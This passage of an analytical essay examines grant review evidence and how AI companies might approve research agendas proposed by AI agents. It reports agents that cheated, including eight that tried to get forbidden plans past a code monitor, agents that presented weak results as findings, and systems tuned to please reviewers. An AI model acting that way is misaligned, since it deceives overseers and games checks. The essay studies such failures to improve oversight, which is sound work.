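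An earlier study of neuroscience was more favorable to models. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BrainBench. Models and neuroscientists saw two versions of a recent paper's abstract, one real and one with altered findings, and had to pick the real one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models did better than the neuroscientists and were more accurate when they were more confident. According to Wen and colleagues, even a small model trained for the task was right more than 80% of the time.

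However, researchers write an abstract's introduction after they know the result, so the background can hint at the answer in a way that a grant proposal's cannot. If they found that a brain region helps people recognize faces, they will probably introduce the study with earlier work that points in that direction. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. The models rated each version of an abstract by how likely its wording was, so a high score may show only that they are good at finding statistical patterns in abstracts, not that they can reason through an experiment.

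Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and it did at least as well as human forecasters. Many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so memory alone is unlikely to explain this. However, the experiments measured how ordinary people react to messages, a subject that a model's training data covers extensively, so the result is little evidence about whether a model can forecast what a new drug will do to a cell.

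### When researchers carried out the ideas

In all these tests, forecasters predicted a measured result, whereas grant reviewers rate a plan's overall promise. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, collected ratings more like those of grant reviewers. They recruited more than 100 language-model researchers to write ideas and to review them alongside an AI system's ideas, without knowing who had written which. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

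In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 other researchers to carry out the ideas, and assigned each one an idea at random from their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished work. The table shows average scores from 1 to 10 (best).

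| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated the AI's ideas higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution, and lower afterward. The ratings of the AI's ideas fell significantly more, so reviewers had overrated those ideas on paper. Harsher standards for finished work cannot explain this, because three of the four ratings barely changed for the human ideas. The study doesn't establish that the AI's ideas were worse after execution, because the differences were not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once.

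Weak execution is also an unlikely explanation. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the main idea, and reviewers judged the projects in both groups to be about equally faithful to the original plans. Some AI plans were less practical. One called for a dataset that does not exist, and six proposed studies with human judges, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. But even without those six, the ratings of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

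The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler reason. Reviewers who had only a plan often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and weak experiments that the earlier reviewers had seldom mentioned. A larger panel would not correct the earlier reviewers' optimism if most of its members shared it.

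Ratings before and after execution were weakly related within each group. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. But each group had only about 20 projects, so chance could easily hide a true correlation of 0.3. All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, and reviewers may be better at judging plans in fields with more established theories.

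### Language models as grant reviewers

Some funders already use language models in grant review. The Spanish foundation la Caixa, for example, uses them to find applications unlikely to succeed, and people then check the proposed rejections. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), which describes this example, tested six models on 2,267 applications to two UK research councils.

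The best model was Gemma 3 27B, which is small enough to run on a secure computer without sending confidential proposals elsewhere. The average of ten scores from the model for each application had a correlation of 0.26 with the human reviewers' average score. The correlation with a single reviewer's score was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers, even though the model saw only part of each application.

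The model agreed less with the funding panels. Its correlation with a single panel member was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two members. But panel members had read the same reviews before scoring, which probably made them agree more with each other.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that models might help identify the weakest applications. If a funder used this model to reject the bottom 10%, it would lose about 5% of the applications that reviewers would place in the top fifth, compared with 10% if it rejected the same number at random. This estimate assumes that the model's scores and the reviewers' averages are normally distributed. A human check would therefore still be worthwhile.

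The study compared the model's scores only with reviewers' opinions, so it doesn't show whether the model can predict results. Suppose the reviewers' average scores have a correlation of 0.2 with results, and the model's scores are informative only because they partly match the reviewers'. The model's scores would then correlate with results at only about 0.05. A model's scores might also reflect something that reviewers miss, but finding out would require following the projects to see how they turn out.

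*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) found a similar level of agreement on 142 Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. The average correlation between models' and experts' scores was 0.22. Gemma had the highest correlation, 0.33, when it read only titles and summaries, but this fell to 0.24 when it read the full applications. The sample is too small to show that the extra text reduced agreement with the experts, but there is no sign that Gemma made good use of the detailed plans.

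*Perception of Open Science Practices on Reproducibility Among Reviewers of Grant Proposals*, by Dewi, DeVito and colleagues, does compare human referees' forecasts with results. In a mock grant review that began on April 7, 2025, referees read proposals for projects that have already produced published studies and predict whether the findings can be reproduced. One of the two groups of referees uses a checklist of open-science practices. The researchers expected an AUC of about 0.50 without the checklist, equivalent to guessing, and about 0.65 with it.

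The analysis was still under way on June 5, 2025, when 15 referees had completed 89 reviews of 60 proposals. The plan was to use at least 100. Only 29 proposals had reviews from both groups, too few to detect the expected difference reliably. The study also did not assign the checklist at random, so differences between the referees could affect the comparison.

### From single experiments to research agendas

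A funder would also want to know whether an idea is worth pursuing. A method can beat its rivals on a standard test and have no further use, and an experiment that scores poorly may show why a whole approach fails. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, came closer to measuring influence. In 624 trials across 52 topics, they gave models a field's papers up to a certain date, asked for up to five research ideas, and checked whether later papers pursued them.

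Vague ideas have an advantage in such a test. "Make language models more reliable" will match some later paper, while a proposal for a particular training method may match none. A family of small models that produced broader ideas scored higher than GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from breadth. The results also depended on which model judged the matches and how close a match had to be. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what researchers will work on, which may be a passing fashion.

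Research agendas also involve many decisions. Suppose a program requires five choices, each between two directions, and a judge picks the better one 77% of the time. If the choices are independent, the judge will get all five right only 27% of the time. A wrong choice doesn't have to ruin the program, because each result can inform the next decision.

Wang and colleagues tested repeated choices in simulated research runs, each with eight rounds of three experiments. A model that started with records from the same setting achieved a best result 15.8% better than one that started without any. But every experiment changed the same original recipe, so none built on an earlier success. In a real program, the first result may determine which later experiments are possible. The projects in Si and colleagues' study lasted longer, but 103 hours is less than three weeks of full-time work, and an NIH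 grant usually supports several years of research.

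## Approving research agendas proposed by AI systems

AI companies now have a problem similar to a grant panel's. Their systems can suggest more experiments than anyone has the computing power to run, so people have to choose among them before seeing the results.

### What people still decide

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By the company's count, AI agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organization in mid-August, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

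Anthropic has reported that its model, Claude, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A person may still have chosen the task, so the figure doesn't show who chooses the research direction. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people have the advantage for now in research judgment, including deciding which problems matter.

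Anthropic has also tested models on smaller decisions. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best from April 2026 won 64%. Because the company deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, a colleague with average judgment might also have won most of the comparisons. The results therefore don't show that the newer model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

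### Automated researchers with and without a scoreboard

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the well-defined job of reducing ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw the model's score on several public tests before proposing another.

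Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers worked on seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because each person's idea got one attempt while the agents' result was the best of about 150.

A second comparison is more relevant to approving agendas. The team started 30 runs from experienced researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both sets reached similar scores. But the agents could drop a human idea after giving it a fair try, and a poor start wastes little time when the next attempt takes half an hour. It would waste far more in a program where the first result takes a year.

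In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no ready-made score. They gave an agent six days and $3,000 worth of model use to answer the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The scientists who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach, but their complaints were basic, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

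The agents started with sensible plans, proposing directions that, according to Kirgis and colleagues, closely mirrored those the human researchers had taken. The agents then tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as real findings. A reviewer who saw only the plans would have had good reason to approve them. Approving an AI system's agenda therefore also requires judging whether the system can carry it out.

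### Leike, Wentworth and Carlsmith

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, disagree about how hard such judgments are. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. If he is right, people can hand much of the work to AI systems and check the results. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that evaluation is often no easier, because someone who doesn't understand a problem well may not recognize a good solution to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the difficulty depends on the type of research, because people can check empirical work against experiments but often can't do the same for conceptual work, such as an argument about how a future system would reason.

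The grant evidence supports Leike's claim as far as effort goes, because reading a proposal takes far less time than writing one. It supports the claim less on accuracy, because reviewers' scores predict results only weakly. But his claim also covers finished research, and journal and conference reviewers seem able to recognize weak papers, so the claim could hold for finished research but not for agendas. He also expects evaluators to have help from AI tools, which the panels in the grant studies did not have.

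Wentworth's view fits the evidence that reviewers agree poorly about strong proposals, and the finding by Su and colleagues that scientists know something about their own papers that reviewers' scores leave out. But few studies have compared proposers' and judges' forecasts of the same results, so the grant evidence cannot show which of them forecasts better. Weak judgment can also be useful, since choosing proposals by scores that correlate with results at only 0.2 still works better on average than choosing at random.

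Carlsmith's distinction is less useful for judging plans than for judging results. Most of the grants in these studies paid for empirical biomedical research, and reviewers still had trouble ranking the proposals, because an experiment can't settle a question until someone runs it. The distinction also doesn't explain why the agents did well in one of the tests above and badly in the other, since both involved empirical machine-learning research. The agents did well in the test where people had set the measure of success in advance.

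Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, reach a similar view in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They borrow Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. The researchers put steering a body of research in this second group, including deciding which directions are worth pursuing. They expect that people overseeing advanced AI researchers will eventually resemble a funding body evaluating the output of a grant.

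They also argue that alignment research requires a judgment call even when the experiments give clear results. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous system by releasing it, so they test weaker models or measure something related, and then have to decide what the results imply. This kind of problem arose in an Anthropic project where AI agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing, but despite the nearly perfect score, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

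### Choosing the best of ten agendas

Suppose an AI system proposes ten research agendas and a company can run only one. If quality follows a normal curve, a perfect judge would gain about 1.54 standard deviations in quality over a random choice. A judge whose scores correlate with quality at 0.2 would gain a fifth of that, or about 0.31.

Now suppose the system learns to write proposals that please this judge, while the quality of its agendas stays the same. Quality accounts for 4% of the variance in the judge's scores (0.2 squared). The other 96% comes from things like the judge's tastes and how well each proposal reads. If writing for the judge makes this other variance four times as large, it grows from 0.96 to 3.84, and the total variance grows from 1 to 3.88. The correlation falls to 0.2 ÷ √3.88, or about 0.10, and the gain falls to about 0.16, half of what it was.

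Persuasive writing distorts a judge's ranking of research agendas only if it helps some agendas more than others. If every agenda became more persuasive by the same amount, the ranking would not change. It would be worse if the weakest agendas gained the most, because the judge could then score them above stronger ones.

Asking for more agendas helps even a weak judge, as long as none of them is misleading. The best of 1,000 is about 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the judge with a correlation of 0.2 would gain about 0.65 standard deviations. But a larger pool is also more likely to contain a proposal with a flaw the judge can't see. If one agenda in 200 is worthless but reads better than any honest one, a judge will pick a worthless agenda about 5% of the time when choosing from ten and more than 99% of the time when choosing from 1,000.

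### Proposals written to win approval

Scientists already use language models to write grant applications. *AI Helps Prepare Grant Applications but Narrows the Diversity of Scientific Ideas* (Kovalenko, 2026) is a Ukrainian summary of a Times Higher Education article about an analysis of roughly 6,000 applications to NIH and the National Science Foundation, along with 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025. Projects with more AI-generated text were closer in meaning to previously funded projects.

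AI help could therefore make proposals more alike as well as more polished, but this correlation doesn't establish that. Scientists with conventional projects may be more willing to let a model write them up. Software that compares texts may also rate proposals as similar because of their phrasing rather than their science. A proposal that resembles earlier winners also isn't necessarily weak. To measure the effect of polish alone, a funder could have a model rewrite some proposals without changing the science, then send the original and rewritten versions to different reviewers and compare the scores.

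Training an AI system to win approval strengthens the incentive to imitate past winners. In the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave the most novel proposals the lowest scores. A system rewarded by similar reviewers would learn to stop proposing highly novel work, even if nobody intended it to.

Bowkis and colleagues think the same pressure affects errors. Training a system on people's approval removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. People then see fewer mistakes and may conclude that the work has improved more than it has.

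A system may also try to deceive its reviewers. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to describe each method in a short paper before training a model with it. A separate AI model checked the agent's code against the rules, and another check compared the code with the paper. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Agents mostly cheated by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. One such agent planned to use training data that copied the form of a sycophancy test, and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern."

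None of these eight attempts produced one of the top three methods for its fault. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only the cheating their monitor caught. The reviewer also had an unusually easy job, because the rules were specific and it could read the code. A reviewer has nothing comparable to check when an agent claims that its agenda will matter in three years.

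### Where the comparison with grants breaks down

An approver's task is easier than a grant panel's, partly because AI experiments can be fast and cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. A company can try several agendas before committing to one, and it can repeat an agenda to see how much of a good result was luck.

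An organization that reviews research agendas proposed by AI systems can also run agendas that its reviewers rejected. A grant funder is unlikely to try the randomized test of peer review that Lindner and Nakamura wanted, but with short AI experiments, such a test may take a few hours on one computer chip.

The volume of proposals could also make the task harder. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. If each proposed one agenda a week, and a person spent two hours reading each agenda, the company would need 1,500 full-time reviewers. Anthropic already relies on heavy filtering for safety monitoring, where an automatic system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and people see about 50 of the most urgent.

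Companies will probably use AI reviewers to keep up with AI-written agendas, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each AI reviewer's scores correlate with quality at 0.2. If the reviewers' errors were unrelated, averaging ten reviewers would raise the correlation to about 0.54. If half of each reviewer's error variance were shared by all of them, ten reviewers would reach only about 0.27, and a hundred would reach about 0.28. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors because AI systems often have the same training data and methods. If the same model writes and reviews the agendas, the proposer may share these errors too.

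Using a mix of human reviewers and different models would reduce this problem. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a language model might replace one human reviewer in the early stages of grant review, or provide a separate score that helps reveal bias. A reviewer whose errors differ from everyone else's can improve the average even if slightly less accurate than the rest.

A wrong choice can also do much more harm here than in grant funding. If NIH funds a poor project, it loses the money and the chance to support a better one, and later research can correct any false findings. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on such later correction. If a company wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe, it may release the system before anyone finds the mistake.

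### Pilots and staged approval

A pilot project replaces some of the forecasting with evidence, and pilots improved choices in the experiments by Foster and colleagues. The table extends the example of ten agendas. It assumes that the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.2 and pilot results at 0.5, and that the errors in the two measures are unrelated.

| How the company chooses one agenda | Gain over a random choice, in standard deviations |
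|---|---|
| The judge picks the best of ten | 0.31 |
| Pilots for three random agendas | 0.42 |
| Pilots for the judge's top three | 0.63 |
| Pilots for all ten | 0.77 |

A weak judge is still useful here for choosing which agendas to pilot. Three well-chosen pilots provide about four-fifths of the gain from ten. If the company can afford to pilot every agenda, the judge adds very little, because optimally combining its assessments with the pilot results would raise the gain only from 0.77 to about 0.80.

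The figures depend on how well a short trial represents the full agenda. Chen and colleagues note that some alignment failures may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. They suggest training models to forecast which experiments will work and looking for cheap early measurements that predict expensive later ones. A company could check an early measurement by running a few agendas to the end, including some that did badly in their short trials.

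Requiring a pilot also favors questions that people already know how to study. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two projects on AI-driven news. One concerns a widely used English-language system and has data, measures and early results. The other concerns a language with few speakers, and researchers might spend the first year creating the conditions for research. A panel could reasonably call the first project more feasible, but if panels always choose the project that is more ready, the smaller language will remain poorly studied. Similarly, a company that requires a quick pilot will keep approving agendas that have an existing benchmark. For agendas without one, the first stage of funding could go toward building a way to measure progress.

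The best score among many pilots also tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and only measurement error separated them, the winner's score would overstate its true quality by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. The winner therefore needs a fresh test. Chen and colleagues used a test that the agents never saw, then examined the selected methods in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. The methods still did better than the untrained models on almost all of the faults.

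Approving an agenda in stages would help with failures like those Kirgis and colleagues observed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious research targets within the first ten hours of a six-day project, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. A person checking on the second day could have seen that the agents were no longer pursuing the plans that had looked promising. ARPA-E's program directors use milestones for a similar purpose.

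Feedback alone would probably not have been enough. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without an acceptance. These reviews raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An approver would do better to release perhaps a tenth of the budget at first, and the rest only after the agent has fixed specific problems. The approver should write down these conditions in advance, so that the agent can't replace a difficult goal with an easier one and still claim success.

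Strict early deadlines would also stop some good projects that start slowly. An approver could allow for this by asking after each stage whether the researchers learned something that makes the next stage more promising, instead of requiring a positive result.

### Judging results instead of plans

When the work is cheap and harmless, a company could skip most of the approval step and judge the results instead. This would correct the kind of optimism about AI-written ideas that Si and colleagues found, even if reviewers got no better at predicting results.

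Reviewers can trust a system's results only as much as they trust the account of how it produced them. Chen and colleagues required a description of each method before training began and did not let the agent change it afterwards, so no agent could invent a new rationale to fit a result. A company could also have a different team or model rerun the most important experiments. It should record every attempt, because one success in 150 tries means something different from one success in two.

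Sound results can still mislead an approver who treats them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing evidence that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how such systems behave, the tenth paper adds far less evidence than it seems to. An approver could identify the assumptions the papers share and first fund work that tests them.

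A project that trains a model to behave dangerously in order to study it, or that gives an agent access to outside computers, needs a safety review before it starts, because waiting for results would be too late. When reviewers have a definite rule to apply, such as a limit on what the agent may access, they can judge safety more reliably than they can predict scientific importance.

### Varied agendas and reviewers' records

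Ten agendas from one AI system may be ten versions of the same idea. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to reduce sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% came from a single family of training methods. If ten agendas share an approach and their quality is therefore correlated at 0.8, even a perfect judge who picks the best one gains only about 0.69 standard deviations in quality, compared with 1.54 when the agendas are unrelated.

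A company could ask several different models for agendas, or require some of the agendas to use different approaches. Chen and colleagues tried the second option on two faults, power-seeking and sycophancy, by having a language model reject methods that were not novel enough. Scores on the main tests were as good as before or better, but in the simulated conversations the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. They also found no correlation between the variety of methods the agents tried and how well the agents did. Variety may not improve the average result, so the best reason for it is to protect against a mistake that similar agendas all share.

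Fast experiments would also let a company learn which of its reviewers to trust. Each reviewer could record a forecast and their confidence in it before an experiment starts, and the company could compare the forecasts with the results. The company would need about 190 forecasts from a reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between the forecasts and the results. A grant reviewer who scores ten proposals a year would need almost 20 years to make that many, and the last results would arrive later still. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tested about 150 methods in no more than two days, so a reviewer could build up a record that long within weeks if they can read the plans quickly enough.

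To measure its reviewers' skill, the company would need to run a random sample of the agendas they rejected. Otherwise, range restriction would hide much of that skill. A reviewer's record can also go out of date, since a proposing system that learns what the reviewer likes may find ways to earn high scores for weak agendas. Regular tests with new systems and new kinds of questions would help detect this.

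Bowkis and colleagues propose testing judgment on longer projects by using completed research that is too recent to be in a model's training data, so that the right answers are known but the model can't have memorized them. People who don't know the results could take the same test. Unlike half-hour experiments, this would provide evidence about decisions that took human researchers months to resolve. But it would leave out most of the projects that were never funded or that researchers abandoned without publishing, so a judge could do well on it without being able to recognize a good idea that everyone else had rejected.
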